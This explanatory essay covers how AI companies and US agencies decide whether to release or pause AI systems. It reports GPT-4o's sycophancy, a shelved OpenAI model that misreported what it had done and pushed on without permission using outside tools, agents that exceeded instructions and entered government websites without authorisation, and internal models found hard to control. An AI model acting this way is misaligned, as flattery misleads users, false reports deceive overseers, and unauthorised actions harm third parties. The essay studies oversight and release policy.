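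OpenAI had tested the update on prepared questions, run safety evaluations, and asked in-house experts to talk to the model. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. The checks that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

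The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The model generally scored well on the prepared questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

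The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because people often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model could earn high ratings for the behaviour that made it harmful. Testing it on ten times as many users would only have measured their approval more precisely. The benefits office could make the same mistake by asking caseworkers how much they like the agent. They might rate it highly because its explanations sound confident, even while they approve its wrong stops.

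OpenAI began releasing its GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday, and monitored the results for the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The rollback was quick, but OpenAI did most of its monitoring after the release was complete, so a staged release with a pause between steps could have exposed far fewer people.

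OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block future launches, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to have volunteers try some models before release, and said it would announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

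The new rule has a drawback. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and notes that new models are often odd in ways that are hard to pin down. If any vague worry could block a launch indefinitely, a company would release very little, and testers might learn to keep their doubts to themselves. A better rule would let unease delay a launch for a fixed time, perhaps a week, while somebody works out how to test for the suspected problem. For sycophancy, the testers could have posed as users with opposite opinions, asked the model the same question, and counted how often it agreed with both.

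### A release that OpenAI dropped

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

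The second problem was closely connected to the model's strengths, as Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A deployer that weighed benefit against risk might have released the model because it was so capable. OpenAI's decision looks more like a fixed limit, since the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and its other abilities didn't make up for that. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes the decision as final for this model, whereas Beaumont calls it a delay.

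OpenAI used its measurements of deception mainly to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 deception was one reason it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision fits the rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the company's preset "Critical" threshold for hacking. A week before the decision, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The heads of AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the decision. Stopping a release is easier when the public and the government are already worried, and OpenAI faced little of that pressure in April 2025.

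The commercial cost may also have been modest. OpenAI said it would focus on making later, more capable models safer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The benefits office would find it harder to refuse its agent if no replacement were coming.

### What Anthropic delayed

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down, and news organisations gave different accounts of what it had delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in releases. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to a model's release and limits on employees' use of it.

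In the essay itself, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three separate decisions.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse weren't good enough | Until the classifiers improve |
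| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No fixed period |

The six weeks therefore apply only to pretraining. Each kind of delay protects against a different risk. Pausing releases keeps the public from misusing a finished model, and restricting internal use limits what that model can do inside the company. Delaying pretraining gives the company time to prepare before a more capable model exists, but it doesn't protect anyone from existing models.

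Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These moves may be better evidence of changed priorities than the delay, because they are harder to reverse and take people away from building models.

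Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days, so the company's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait he proposed.

The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News. One day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence against the common fear that investors will always punish caution.

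### Doubts about the companies' restraint

A delay that a company announces, measures and ends by itself is difficult for outsiders to check. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would expose such a trick. That depends on staff being able to speak without losing their jobs, and on outsiders being able to check what they say. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators "employee-like access". This should make employees' claims easier to check.

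Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Axios report is not a survey, so it doesn't establish how widely employees share these doubts. Still, when staff take such doubts to reporters, managers should ask whether the internal channels for raising concerns are working.

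Other critics think the delays are real but too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an early pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

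A six-week delay also looks smaller when compared with the pace of development. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that once took 52 weeks would take 26, or 32 with the delay.

The opposite charge is that calls for slowing down serve the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Amodei had already acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation draws this accusation.

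The charge is stronger for some proposals than for others. Compulsory testing and audits cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they could protect incumbents. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly restricts the leaders and lets others catch up. Amodei's strategy makes the conflict of interest hard to avoid. He argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards more effectively when it leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that believes this has a safety reason for doing what its shareholders would want anyway. Its motives are a reason to have somebody else write and enforce the rules, though they don't determine whether a rule is good.

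### A binding rule for government users

Rules of this kind already exist for some organisations that use AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, better known as memorandum M-25-21, applies to US federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued it in April 2025.

The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* explains that a use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, and keep monitoring them for harm, according to ML Strategies (2025), a lobbying and consulting firm. They must also train the people who operate them. Agencies had until April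 3, 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the systems.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must publish their waivers, track them centrally and report them to OMB, according to the law firm Wiley in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. This is a good model for recording exceptions because somebody has to put a name and a reason to each one.

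Letting chief AI officers waive safety requirements is a weaker model of independent review, because they are also responsible for spreading AI through their agencies. OMB tells agencies to "accelerate and scale AI adoption", and the White House described the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The benefits office would have the same problem if its project manager approved exceptions to the launch rules.

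After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department, NASA, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were among those that had met the requirements. Others still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had reclassified their systems, so the requirements no longer applied.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues found that the agencies' public inventories also show sensitive uses falling outside the high-impact category. An agency under pressure has a reason to reclassify a system rather than waive a requirement, because a waiver leaves a published record of what was set aside, while reclassification can remove the system from the rules altogether. OMB could reduce that incentive by requiring the same signature and published reason for both.

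Honest people could disagree about what the definition covers. M-25-21 doesn't bind a city, but suppose a federal office used the same benefits agent. Caseworkers record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, so the office could claim that the agent's output isn't a principal basis for stopping payments. It would then not have to test the system before release, although the safety of the arrangement depends on how often caseworkers catch the agent's mistakes. Even an office that accepted the high-impact label could comply fully and still have a dangerous agent, because OMB requires certain practices but doesn't set a maximum error rate.

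### What other organisations do

There are few good figures on how many organisations test AI before release, or have stopped a system because of what they found. Much of the available evidence comes from companies with something to sell. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gradient Flow for Pacific AI, which sells AI governance software, 75% of organisations had a policy on AI use, but only 48% monitored their live systems for problems such as inaccuracy and misuse. Pressure to deploy quickly was the most commonly named obstacle to better governance, at 45%. Pacific AI benefits if readers conclude that they need more governance, and people who answer such a survey are probably more interested in the subject than most. The gap between policies and monitoring is still plausible, because writing a policy costs much less than monitoring a live system.

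S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 companies in North America and Europe in 2025 and found that 42% had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The companies named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles, so the 42% covers both projects that were too expensive and projects that seemed unsafe. We can't tell from it how often a test result stopped a system that managers wanted to launch.

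Each year, the benefits office could publish which releases its reviewer examined, which ones the director refused or changed, which exceptions were still open, and how long staff waited for an answer to an objection. Residents could then see whether a safety finding had ever changed a launch date.
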